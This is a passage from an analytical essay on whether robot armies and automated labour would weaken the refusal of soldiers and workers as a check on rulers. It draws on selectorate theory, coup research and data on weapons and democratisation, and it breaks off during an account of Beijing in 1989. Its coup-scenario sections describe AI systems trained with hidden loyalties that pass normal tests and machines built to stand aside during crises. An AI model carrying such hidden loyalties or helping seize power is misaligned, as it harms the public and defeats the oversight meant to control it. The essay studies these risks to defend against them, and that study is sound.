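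Suppose a ruler depends on 100,000 soldiers and police and has $200 million a year to keep them loyal. He could give each of them $2,000, or he could spend the money on a water system worth $3,000 a year to every household, including theirs. The water system would buy more loyalty, so he builds it, and the rest of the country gets clean water too. Now suppose machines replace the soldiers and police, and he depends on only 1,000 officials and technicians. The same money would give each of them $200,000, so he has no reason except kindness to build the water system.

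A small coalition is also harder for a rival to break up. To take power, a challenger has to win over at least one of the ruler's supporters. He can offer that person a large bribe now, but he can't credibly promise a place in his own coalition later. In the model, the chance of getting one is *W/S*. A supporter who stays with the ruler keeps his private benefits for certain, and over future years that certainty is worth

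δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − *W/S*) × *u(z)*

Here *u(z)* is the value of one year's private benefits, and δ is the weight a supporter gives to next year compared with this one. With a δ of 0.55, which Zeilberger uses in a numerical example, loyalty is worth an extra 0.61 years of private benefits if the coalition is half the selectorate, and 1.19 years if it is 300 people out of 10,000. Each year's benefits would probably also be larger in the smaller coalition.

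Heather Roff, who studies the ethics and politics of autonomous weapons, applied this theory to them in a 2016 essay for Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics. Most of the debate at the time concerned war between states, but Roff argued that authoritarian governments would want the weapons for use at home, and that those unable to develop them would buy them openly or on a black market. A ruler who can oppress people cheaply and reliably has less need to give them anything. He doesn't have to worry that an autonomous weapon will turn against his policies or demand higher pay. He might even frighten the remaining members of his coalition into supporting him without paying them.

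Roff considers the objection that leaders need large bureaucracies, and that the people in them will always want something in return. She replies that nobody has yet seen a system of oppression that didn't rely on "fickle humans". That is a fair warning against assuming that the future will resemble the past, but she doesn't explain who would collect taxes and run the ministries. Autonomous weapons alone would shrink the coalition but not eliminate it, and to shrink it much further, the ruler would have to automate the offices as well.

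She also considers whether people would eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror, and concludes that this would depend on the regime's money, foreign aid and technology. Her argument about incentives doesn't depend on whether they would, because a ruler may buy the weapons thinking they will keep him in power, even if he turns out to be wrong.

A ruler might be at greatest risk of a coup halfway through automating his army. The original model assumes that his supporters are sure of keeping their places. Zeilberger considers the opposite extreme, in which they are as unsure of their future under him as under a challenger, as they might be under a leader given to purges. The ruler then has to match the challenger's best offer and has nothing left for himself. Automation could create the same uncertainty without a purge. A general who has seen machines replace his regiments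 might reasonably fear that they will replace him too, and he may still have enough human troops to attempt a coup.

### The operators and mechanics who remain

Even a ruler with thousands of armed machines would need programmers, repairers and suppliers, who can also refuse. A reader commenting under Roff's essay imagines riot-control robots that still need a lot of remote supervision. But unlike soldiers, the operators would be unarmed, and they could work in a handful of buildings, so a few armed loyalists could guard many of them.

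According to the comment, robots could also make it easier to suppress protests without creating martyrs. A policeman may shoot because he thinks his life is in danger, but a government that risks losing only a machine can hold back and use non-lethal weapons. Fewer protesters would be killed, but such killings have also helped turn small protests into large ones.

Mechanics and suppliers can also refuse to support a ruler, but their refusal takes longer to have an effect than soldiers' would. If repair crews walk out on the morning of a demonstration, machines that are already charged and armed can still clear the square that evening. The strike starts to hurt only when batteries wear out and parts break, and a ruler who expects trouble can stockpile spares. Still, the need for support staff is a serious check on a government facing months of unrest.

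Of the checks on a ruler, the threat of a walkout would weaken most directly as automation spread, because a walkout would stop nothing once machines did the repairs and made the parts. Programmers might be replaced before or after mechanics, depending on which work AI first learns to do well enough without supervision.

### Losing the strike and the mutiny

Besides making robots cheap, automating civilian work could make states less dependent on their people, whom they have relied on for work and taxes as well as for soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has done much to keep governments roughly in line with what people want, perhaps more than elections have. For example, states have to educate people to get skilled workers, and they have often had to extend political rights to get a motivated army.

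In the selectorate model, a government's income is *R* + *Nrφ(g)*. *R* is money that doesn't come from taxing residents' work, such as oil revenue. *N* is the number of residents, *r* is the tax rate, and *φ(g)* is what each resident produces, which rises with public goods such as schools and roads. A ruler who depends on taxes has a selfish reason to build schools, because he collects part of the extra output. If machines produce nearly everything, more of his income comes from them, much like *R*, and educating people adds little to his income.

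Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on such income a rentier state. Oil-rich governments can often ignore the public more easily because they don't have to ask it for taxes, and they can use oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Forethought and Smith both expect automation to produce something similar. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The institutions a country has before the money arrives may matter as much as the money.

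*Is Democracy a Fad* (Garfinkel 2021) starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy when they fear revolt and can tolerate the policies voters would choose. Industrialisation strengthened both conditions by bringing workers together in cities, where they could organise, and giving factory owners a reason to want an educated workforce. Full automation might reverse these effects. Strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force if nobody needed workers or conscripts, and automated policing could make revolts less frightening. Elites would also have more to lose from voting, because a large population living on welfare might demand that the owners of the machines share far more of their wealth.

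If a country automates only its army or only its civilian work, people keep one strong way to resist. A ruler with a robot army who still needs human workers can suppress protests, but he can't easily force a surgeon or an engineer to do careful work, and he loses money with every worker he kills or drives abroad. A general strike might still force him to make concessions. If machines do the civilian work but the army is still human, a strike is useless, but soldiers may refuse to fire on their unemployed brothers and sisters. In its slides, the American research company NSI (2020) likewise blames the threat to democracy on the combination of industrial and military automation, because people lose value "as workers and soldiers" at the same time.

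Each kind of resistance also helps the other. Strikers who stop the trains make it harder to move troops, and troops who refuse to break a strike make it likely to succeed. Losing both could therefore weaken people's power to resist more than the two separate losses would suggest.

One common answer to mass unemployment is for the state to tax the machines and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this could make people more dependent on the state just as the state becomes less dependent on them. Workers today can put pressure on a government by striking, but a government that pays everyone's income could put pressure on its people by stopping payments to those it photographed at a demonstration.

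AI surveillance would add to the imbalance by helping governments identify organisers and break up protests before they grew. It could also replace some of the informers that Arendt thought every totalitarian ruler needed.

People would not necessarily be poor or mistreated under such rulers. In a very rich automated economy, a comfortable income for everybody might cost the ruler almost nothing. Von Knebel suggests that elites might keep providing basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such autocracies could be unusually stable because people liked them. Elections might also continue to work if those who controlled the machines accepted the results. But people would have less power to insist on these things if their rulers changed their minds.

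### Three routes to control of the machines

Robot soldiers help a ruler only if they obey him. The 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, describes how one person or a small group might get that obedience. Its scenarios show how a coup could happen but do not estimate how often coups would occur.

The most open route is to make the machines loyal to an institution's leader. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can reasonably argue that military robots should follow his orders. In one of the report's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots as tension with a rival rises. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority if the two conflict. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances obey illegal orders from him that could enable a coup, even if nobody intended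 one when the army bought them.

Military AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might have the company's AI systems secretly train their successors to serve him, and those successors could pass the loyalty on until it reached a military system. The machines would behave normally in tests and act on that loyalty only when he told them to. In 2025 Forethought judged it very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it took so much technical work. Like the check soldiers provide when they can refuse orders, this safeguard depends on people, in this case engineers who might notice something odd and talk about it. If AI did the engineering, fewer people would be in a position to notice.

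The remaining route is to have much better AI than anyone else, which could work even if the army had bought no robots. A small group could use the AI to design weapons and then build them in automated factories, with no workers who might alert the authorities. Raising a private army has always been slow and visible because it takes so many people. If the army did have robots, the group might hack them, disabling some and using the rest.

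Rebels might hack a robot army and turn it on its owners, even if support work were automated too, and people sometimes cite this as a reason not to fear such armies. But whoever had the best AI for finding flaws would have the advantage, and that is more likely to be a government or a leading AI company than a protest movement. Forethought also warns that one company's AI might design most of an army's systems and reuse the same software, so that most of them shared the same flaws.

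A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army. In a 2025 AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won. They seize the radio station, announce that the generals support them, and count on everyone else's silence to make the announcement look true.

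Machines could make that inaction easier to arrange. Davidson suggests that a coup might succeed with only 10 per cent of the machines secretly loyal to the plotter, if the other 90 per cent were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. A machine that stops when in doubt may therefore not always be safe. Stopping would protect a crowd that a ruler had ordered the machines to attack, but it would help a plotter who had surrounded parliament with a few loyal machines.

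### A hundred refusals or one

Machines that run the same software would also change how refusals add up. Suppose an operation needs 100 units and fails if more than 30 of them refuse. If the units are soldiers who decide independently, each with a probability *p* of refusing, the chance that the operation fails is

P(fail) = Σ C(100, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 31 to 100

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* refusers out of 100. If the units are machines that all run one model and all make the same decision, the operation fails whenever the model refuses, so the chance is simply *p*. An army might also buy from several suppliers. The table includes a force with five different models, each running 20 machines and deciding independently. That operation fails if at least two of the models refuse.

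| Probability of refusal | 100 independent soldiers | Five models, 20 machines each | One model in all 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Fails about 97 times in 100 | 66 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| 0.2 | Fails less than once in 100 | 26 in 100 | 20 in 100 |

If each soldier has a 0.4 probability of refusing, an average of 40 refuse, and the number rarely falls to the limit of 30. Replacing the soldiers with identical machines cuts the chance of stopping the operation by more than half. At a probability of 0.2, an average of 20 soldiers refuse and they almost never stop the operation, while identical machines stop it one time in five. At 0.28, soldiers and machines are about equally likely to stop it. Uniform machines can therefore weaken the check when soldiers are fairly reluctant and strengthen it when soldiers are mostly willing.

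Real soldiers don't decide independently, though. They talk in the barracks, watch whether the man beside them raises his rifle, and try to guess who will win. Suppose each soldier refuses with probability 0.7 on half of all days, when the mood is rebellious, and 0.1 on the other half, when it is obedient. The average is still 0.4, but the operation now fails about 50 times in 100 instead of 97, because it almost always fails on rebellious days and almost never on obedient ones. The more soldiers follow one another, the more a regiment resembles a single model, and the less replacing it with machines weakens the refusal check.

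The arithmetic also leaves out the ruler's ability to test a model's obedience in advance. Rehearsing a massacre with soldiers to find out how many would take part might start a mutiny, but he could privately give a copy of the model a simulated order as many times as he liked. If it refused, he could reword the order, claim that the demonstrators were armed, or have the model retrained. A refusal probability of 0.4 in the first test might be close to zero by the day of the operation. The probability therefore means little unless someone other than the ruler controls the model or can at least stop him from changing it.

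The strongest reason not to be sentimental about conscripts is that many human forces have carried out terrible orders. A ruler can choose the units he trusts most, and if each soldier in them has only a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the check in this example almost disappears. Soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered, out of revenge or boredom, and a machine has no such motives. The strength of this objection depends on how often human soldiers have actually refused terrible orders and whether machines would refuse more often, not on whether support work is automated.

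Developers could try to build machines that refuse illegitimate orders. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe the values that the AI developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They compare the model to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", and say it should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* finds this treatment of refusal the most striking part of the document, because people usually reserve the idea of conscientious objection for soldiers, doctors and others with genuine moral commitments. For the protesters, though, whether the machine's commitment is genuine matters less than whether it refuses to fire.

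A model that refused such orders every time would be a stronger check than any army of conscripts, and outsiders could test it, which they can't do with a regiment. But a developer would have to be willing to build it, and an army would have to buy it. Anthropic says it wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. An army would presumably want a specialised model, and a general might object that a machine that refuses unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones by mistake.

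Whoever wanted to remove the refusals would also need engineers to retrain the model, at least for now, and any of them could decline or tell a journalist. If AI took over that work as well, a ruler with access to the training system might be able to change the whole fleet without asking anybody.

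## What historical statistics say about weapons, armies and democracy

Over the past two centuries, better weapons have reduced the number of people a ruler needs to put down a revolt. In the early nineteenth century, a skilled soldier could fire a flintlock musket two or three times a minute and hit someone at most 75 metres away, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*. During the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, the Syrian government used combat helicopters against protesters. It still needed pilots and mechanics who would obey, but far fewer people than it would have needed to do the same damage with muskets. If needing fewer people helps rulers stay in power, autocracies with advanced weapons should be less likely to become democracies.

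In *Jumping the Gun* (2023), the political scientist Hariri and the economist Wingender, both at the University of Copenhagen, tracked the spread of 29 military technologies across all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. The technologies included rifles, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters. They concluded that these weapons had held back democracy around the world by helping autocrats suppress popular resistance.

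### Counting weapons

Hariri and Wingender recorded when each country's army or police first used each technology. They didn't count guns or tanks, because sources from before the twentieth century rarely give numbers. In *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender 2025), which describes a later version of the data, they argue that the date is still informative because armies prefer standard equipment and replace old weapons quickly. For example, Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and within five years had made two million of them, enough for every soldier.

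A country's score is the number of technologies it has reached:

*I*ᵢₜ = Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *d*ᵢⱼₜ is 1 if country *i* in year *t* uses technology *j* or something more advanced of the same kind, and 0 if it doesn't. For example, an army with breech-loading rifles, hand-cranked machine guns and no artillery scores 5. It gets four points for the rifles, because the data set lists three older kinds of firearm, and one for the machine guns.

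The score is crude. A jet fighter adds no more to it than a better musket, and an air force with six jets scores the same as one with six hundred. The score also doesn't fall when a country gives up weapons, so Costa Rica kept its score after it disbanded its army in 1949.

*The Perils of Modern Arms*, by Hariri and Wingender, found that at a given income per person, autocracies with more advanced weapons than the median autocracy were half as likely to democratise as those with less advanced weapons. The University of Copenhagen reports that the yearly chance of a democratic transition differs by about 1.3 percentage points between the best-armed and worst-armed autocracies.

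That difference adds up over time. Suppose a badly armed autocracy has a 3 per cent chance of democratising each year (an invented figure). Its chance of becoming a democracy within thirty years is about 60 per cent. At 1.7 per cent a year, it is about 40 per cent. *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, a summary of Hariri and Wingender's work, puts the gap at 14 percentage points over ten years. This looks slightly high. Ten years at 1.3 points a year adds up to only 13, and the gap would be smaller than that because a country that has already democratised can't do so again the next year.

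Hariri and Wingender also compared the chance of democratisation before and after the start of resistance campaigns against autocracies since 1900. Where the ruler's weapons were below the median, the chance was 15 percentage points higher a year after the campaign began and stayed higher for several more years. Where the weapons were above the median, the increase after a year was small enough to be chance, and after that it was roughly zero. The medians are adjusted for income, the year and each regime's lasting features, so a poor country with second-hand tanks can count as heavily armed for its circumstances.

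This comparison leaves out protests that never began because people expected the army to shoot. If only unusually determined movements challenge a well-armed ruler, the comparison may understate how much his weapons help him.

Since 1816, autocracies with less advanced weapons have democratised twice as often as other autocracies, but most of the difference comes from the years before the Second World War and after 1989. During the Cold War, the superpowers armed and supported friendly dictators, which may have made a ruler's own arsenal less important.

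### Testing whether the weapons were the cause

An autocrat who is already secure may have more money to spend on weapons. Advanced weapons would then accompany stable rule without causing it. To deal with this, Hariri and Wingender used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects a country's weapons but has no other influence on whether it democratises.

Hariri and Wingender's instrument was each country's exposure to weapons that other countries had adopted, with nearby countries counting for more. Suppose there were only two foreign countries, one 500 kilometres away and the other 2,000, and only the nearer one had adopted a new gun. If each country's weight is one divided by its distance, the nearer country counts four times as much, so exposure to the gun is 80 per cent of its maximum. A dictator who buys more guns doesn't change his country's distance from those that already have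 them. They used exposure to predict how advanced each country's weapons would be, and found that more advanced predicted weapons were associated with fewer democratisations.

The method fails if exposure affects democracy in some other way. Weapons often travel the same routes as goods and invading armies, and trade or war can change a government too. Hariri and Wingender therefore tested their instrument and reported that it wasn't correlated with income per person, trade, wars between states or smaller military disputes.

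In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) reran the analysis for the Institute for Replication using the original data and code. They reproduced the main findings and then tested their robustness.

The original score gives an old rifle as much weight as a new jet, so a second version reduces the weight of each technology as it ages. In 2000, a weapon adopted in 1999 had a weight of 1 and one adopted in 1900 had a weight of 1/100. The estimates from the two versions were similar in size and direction, although with the second version some were less statistically significant and the instrument predicted weapons somewhat less strongly.

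To check whether a few unusual cases produced the result, they left out one country at a time, then one decade, then one world region. None of these omissions changed the result much. They also found no statistically detectable difference between oil exporters in OPEC and other countries, or between members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, and non-members. However, the non-OECD estimates were often imprecise, which is a limitation because most autocracies are outside the OECD.

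Their last test raised the most doubt. They shuffled the instrument's values 1,000 times, so that any remaining link with the other variables was accidental, and counted how often the accidental link was at least as strong as the one in the original data.

| What they compared the instrument with | Shuffles out of 1,000 that gave an equally strong link |
|---|---|
| Military technology | 0 |
| Income per person | 1 |
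| Trade | 0 |
| Wars between states | 21 |
| Smaller military disputes | 0 |

A low number for military technology is reassuring, because the instrument is supposed to predict weapons. Low numbers for the other four are a problem, because they suggest that exposure to weapons is also related to income, trade and conflict. Sen and colleagues conclude that the instrument's independence from these is "somewhat less clear" than the main results.

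The shuffling test also has a weakness. It shuffled the instrument's finished values, because rebuilding the instrument for every shuffle would have taken about ten days of computing. Neighbouring countries tend to be similar, and shuffling can destroy that similarity, which may make an ordinary regional pattern look unlikely to have arisen by chance. Some of the contamination might also bias the results against Hariri and Wingender's finding, since countries near Western Europe have tended to get both new weapons and democracy early. The link between advanced weapons and lasting autocracy therefore looks solid, but it is less certain that the weapons caused it.

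### Army size and coups

Among countries that spend the same amount on their forces, those with more advanced weapons also have fewer soldiers, according to a 2024 analysis that Hariri and Wingender cite from their own work. A government that buys such weapons is replacing people with equipment, so the weapons are a fair, though distant, stand-in for robot soldiers.

Large armies do not necessarily protect the public. Hariri and Wingender cite a 2012 study by Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo, which found that countries with more soldiers per inhabitant were also less likely to move to democracy. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is a stronger check when a ruler needs many of them, but a larger army can also suppress more people. Historically, the second effect seems to have been at least as strong. An automated force could weaken the check and increase the capacity for suppression, since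 a ruler could have as many units as a mass army without recruiting anybody.

Advanced weapons made every kind of regime change except a military coup less likely in autocracies. Hariri and Wingender suggest that better weapons make officers more able to seize power but less inclined to. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to keep their officers happy with "new and fancy tanks".

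### Weapons that arrived before wealth

A country can import a tank more quickly than it can build an economy that can make one. In 2010, people in the poorest countries had lower average incomes than people in the richest countries had in 1820. Yet those poor countries had adopted as many military technologies, on average, as the rich ones had by the 1960s, according to Hariri and Wingender.

Hariri and Wingender's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, published in The Journal of Politics, compares how far countries lag behind the leaders in development with how far they lag in weapons. They say a country has a "coercive imbalance" if it lags less in weapons than in development. Most countries outside Western Europe have had one since at least 1850.

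In Western Europe, weapons and civilian industry developed together. Krupp and Vickers were steelmakers before they made guns, and Henry Bessemer invented his process for making cheap steel because he wanted stronger artillery. The factories that armed the state also created a working class and a middle class who wanted political rights. Elsewhere, rulers could buy guns before many of their subjects could demand those rights.

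Using data from 1850 to 2010, Hariri and Wingender found that coercive imbalances led to less democracy, more violent repression and more corrupt bureaucracies. Governments with these imbalances also invested less in censuses and other ways of gathering statistics. Hariri and Wingender explain this much as the last section explained oil states. A ruler whose small, well-equipped army costs less needs less tax revenue and fewer conscripts, and so has less need for censuses and competent officials.

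The journal's staff reproduced the analysis from its data. But the causal claim again depends on how weapons spread from one place to another, so the doubt Sen and colleagues raised about the earlier instrument may apply here too.

If robot soldiers spread as tanks did, many countries would automate their armies before civilian work, the reverse of the order Shulman described. Rich countries might automate civilian work first and their armies later, but a poor autocracy could then import their robot soldiers while its own farms and mines still ran on human labour. Its people might lose the protection of human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on them, long before they shared in any wealth from automation.

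A government may automate its army out of fear of its neighbours and gain an advantage over its own people as a side effect. After allowing for each country's lasting features, Hariri and Wingender found that countries adopted a military technology about two and a half years sooner if they fought a war in the decade after its invention, and about three years sooner if a neighbour adopted it in that decade. Whether a country was a democracy made no clear difference. Countries had good reason to hurry, because between 1816 and 2007 those that started a war with better weapons than their opponent won 89 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for those with worse weapons.

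### Mass armies and the vote

Political thinkers have connected weapons with rights since at least Aristotle, who linked cavalry with oligarchy, infantry with moderate democracy and warships rowed by large crews with radical democracy. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the idea its modern form. In his account, as Hariri and Wingender summarise it, cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, and a state that armed most of its men came under pressure to give them political rights. That pressure eased once tanks and aircraft made huge armies unnecessary.

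Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested what made mass armies grow and shrink, using data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The data covered 443 cases of one country at war in one year. They explain the changes in army size mainly by transport. Before railways, an army had to take most of its food from the land it crossed, and Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they would starve if they stayed put. Trains could bring enough food for millions of men in one place. From the 1970s, cruise missiles and other guided weapons let a government strike from far away without moving a mass army to the battlefield.

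After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war, great powers at war had armies about 2 million larger on average. The share of the population in uniform rose by about two percentage points, from an earlier average of less than 2 per cent. Every additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with roughly 44,000 more troops. After 1970, armies shrank by about 1.2 million on average, and the share of the population in uniform fell by about two percentage points. Onorato and colleagues found no similar jump after 1789, although historians often credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms.

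The evidence on guided weapons is weaker than the evidence on railways. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and they acquired nuclear weapons and much else at about the same time as cruise missiles. Onorato and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out other causes for the link between missiles and smaller armies. Even the railway result depends partly on the two world wars, because leaving out both changes the estimates considerably.

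Their dates also complicate Noah Smith's claim that guns gave ordinary people power from around 1400. Most great powers did not introduce truly universal conscription until late in the nineteenth century. Before that, the middle classes and the rich could usually buy their way out of service, and armies recruited mainly from the poor. Even if guns made peasants useful to kings, kings needed only a small fraction of them for most of the time since 1400.

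Whether mass armies produced rights is harder to establish. Onorato and colleagues found that the share of people mobilised for war was a little over one percentage point higher in democracies. Governments may have given people the vote to get them to fight, or people who already had the vote may have been more willing to fight. Several countries did adopt universal suffrage around the First World War. But the soldiers of China's People's Liberation Army, who fought in the 1940s after land reform had stripped landlords of their privileges, gained equality with their former landlords without gaining democracy. Needing people for an army may lead a ruler to treat them as equals while still governing them all without their consent.

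The history since mass armies declined is more reassuring. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. So rights can outlast the military need that helped create them, although both governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

### Soldiers bought abroad

Some medieval rulers came closer than any modern dictator to having an army with no ties to the population. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs stayed in power in Western Europe and in the Islamic world. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but Christian kings' reigns then grew steadily longer relative to those of Muslim sultans.

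Blaydes and Chaney connect this to how each side recruited soldiers. European kings recruited through feudal lords, who had their own armed men and could insist on limits to royal power. Sultans relied on mamluks, slaves imported from non-Muslim lands to serve as soldiers. Sultans therefore had less need of powerful local families, which left those families with less bargaining power. Blaydes and Chaney suggest this may explain why the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the king, took place in England and not in Egypt.

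Like robot soldiers, mamluks gave a ruler a force from outside the society he governed. A mamluk ordered to act against a crowd in Cairo was less likely than a local recruit to have relatives in it. A sultan who could buy replacements abroad also didn't have to offer local families a share of power in exchange for soldiers, and neither would a ruler with a robot factory.

But the mamluks had ambitions of their own. They ruled Egypt themselves from 1250 to 1517 and controlled most of its farmland as a group, granting parts of it temporarily to individual members, as Blaydes describes in separate work on land rights. A machine that works as designed has no ambition to hold land or rule, though the people who command or program it might. An AI system that developed its own aims would resemble the mamluks more than it would a conventional weapon.

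The sultans were insecure partly because they had come to depend on armed slaves instead of local families. A ruler whose machines reliably obeyed him would depend on neither. Local families would be as weak as they were under the mamluks, but there would be no soldiers who might overthrow him, so he could last much longer. The sultans' shorter reigns therefore don't show that a ruler always becomes less secure when he stops depending on his people.

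The evidence also concerns a bargain among elites. The European lords who restrained their kings were protecting themselves, and peasants may have gained little. Reign length measures restraint only indirectly, since a king can also stay in power for decades through fear. Western Europe and the Islamic world also differed in law, religion and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of recruitment. Scholars even dispute what "feudalism" means, the subject of Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept*.

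### Human crews and the spread of democracy

Every tank and helicopter in Hariri and Wingender's 2023 study had a human crew. Their estimates therefore measure what a ruler gains from needing fewer people, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to a ruler who needs none. If a dictator can hold the capital with 500 carefully chosen men, replacing them with robots may add little to his security. But even chosen men may desert a ruler who seems about to fall, so replacing them could matter more than all the earlier reductions in manpower combined. No country in the data came close enough to needing no soldiers to show which is right.

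Data on armed drones won't fill the gap soon. The 2025 version of the data set covers them from 1995, when the American Predator appeared, but most countries that will eventually buy them may not have done so yet. The Predator has a remote crew, and the data set doesn't separate drones by how autonomous they are. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes the latest version, which covers 31 technologies, including ballistic missiles. Hariri and Wingender had previously left those out because governments rarely use them against their own people.

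The main results, including those on tanks, are also about autocracies that might become democracies. They provide little evidence about whether an elected government with a robot army, in France or South Korea for example, would turn into an autocracy. Courts, opposition parties and a free press could stop a president from misusing the machines, and a dictator in 1900 faced few such obstacles.

Democracy also spread widely over the two centuries in which weapons became much deadlier. Hariri and Wingender can still detect an effect of weapons because they compare autocracies in the same year, which removes any trend that affected all of them equally. Other forces must have outweighed the weapons in many countries. The University of Copenhagen notes that economic development remained a key factor, and that popular uprisings contributed to two in three successful democratisations. Most of that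 development relied on human labour, so these statistics can't show whether countries would still become more democratic if they grew rich without needing people to work.

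## How soldiers have behaved when ordered against crowds

Armies have obeyed about half the time when dictators needed them to put down large, mostly peaceful protests. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer examined 40 of these crises between 1946 and 2014 in *Mass Protests and the Military* (2018). The army used large-scale violence against the protesters in 19, stood aside or backed the protesters in 15, and overthrew the ruler in the other six.

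| What the army did | Crises | Ruler out of office within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Stood aside or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (one result unknown) |

Rulers often lost power even when soldiers obeyed. In Poland in 1970, the army and police crushed a revolt by shipyard workers, but the Communist leader Władysław Gomułka's colleagues soon removed him. Thai soldiers shot demonstrators in 1973 and 1992, and both times the king intervened and the ruling general lost office.

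These rulers were all in serious trouble. Croissant and colleagues counted only protests that had at least 1,000 participants and had continued despite substantial repression, because they assumed that a dictator turns to the army after the police have failed. But *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) reports that nearly 60 per cent of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent campaign. Some of those regimes may be popular, but in others people may stay at home because they expect the soldiers to shoot.

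### How much defection changes the odds

The best-known estimate of how much defection helps a protest movement comes from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to change a regime, end an occupation or win independence. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

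Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection only if the security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Among nonviolent campaigns, such a defection multiplied the odds of success over failure by about 46. The probability of success rises by a much smaller factor, since an even chance would become about 98 per cent, slightly less than double. Their later book puts the effect at a 60 per cent increase in the probability of success, according to E-International Relations' review, *Why Civil Resistance Works*.

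Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without any. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials and other civilians may have abandoned the government in some of those cases. They had expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no statistically significant difference.

The success rates may be too high, because campaigns that the police crush early are less likely to enter the records. In a later version of the same data, 65 of 99 nonviolent campaigns succeeded, or about 66 per cent. Chin and colleagues used a fuller list, in which 152 of 327 succeeded, or about 46 per cent.

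Defection may be a result of a movement's strength as well as a cause of its success. Barany (2013), in *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, argues that generals are more likely to support a government they think is robust and popular than one that looks easy to topple. A general who expects the president to fall next week has good reason to change sides today, but the president might have fallen anyway. Stephan and Chenoweth's data can't separate these possibilities, because each campaign appears only once, for its peak year, and a regiment that changed sides on the last day counts the same as one that did so in the first week. They accept that their design can't establish causation.

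Soldiers who merely follow the winning side still matter, because they turn a ruler's loss of support into a loss of power, often quickly.

### Why some armies fire

According to Barany, an army's decision usually depends most on its own unity, then on how the government has treated it, then on the nature of the protests, and finally on events abroad. Soldiers also respond to how clear their orders are. He contrasts the clear direction the Russian army received during the failed revolution of 1905 with the confusion of February 1917, when the tsar fell.

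He also expects conscripts to be much less willing to shoot than volunteers, because they come from a wider range of society and haven't chosen military life. He lists seven uprisings since 2000 that succeeded against conscript armies, including those in Serbia, Georgia and Tunisia, and four that failed against professional ones, including those in Burma and Bahrain. The list leaves out Syria, where a largely conscript army fired on protesters in 2011.

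Croissant and colleagues' 40 cases provide a rough test of some other explanations. Armies that ran the government used violence in nine of 12 crises, compared with five of 14 in one-party regimes. Armies with a record of serious human rights abuses used violence in 14 of 25 crises, compared with five of 15 for the rest. Officers with a bad record have more reason to fear a trial if the ruler falls.

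The make-up of the crowd was a weaker predictor of army violence than many people would expect. Croissant and colleagues found that the protest movement was broad and socially similar to the army in 15 of the 19 crises in which the army used violence, and that it was also broad in nearly all the crises in which the army didn't. Barany, however, thinks soldiers are far more likely to shoot at radical young men than at a crowd of families.

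Generals usually decide whether troops attack a crowd, but conscripts, who may have relatives among the protesters, influence the decision indirectly. Croissant and colleagues suggest that a general facing a broad, peaceful movement may worry that discipline will collapse if he orders his troops to attack. He may refuse to pass on the order to keep his army together, even if he has no sympathy for the protesters. Eschenauer-Engler (2023), in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises*, criticises most research for treating the army as a single actor. This approach hides how far a general's refusal depends on what he expects his troops to do.

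### Beijing and Leipzig in 1989

In May 1989 China's leaders declared martial law and sent troops to Beijing to end the student-led protests in Tiananmen Square, but crowds surrounded the army's trucks and the troops withdrew. In early June the leaders sent armed troops with orders to clear the square by the morning of the 4th.

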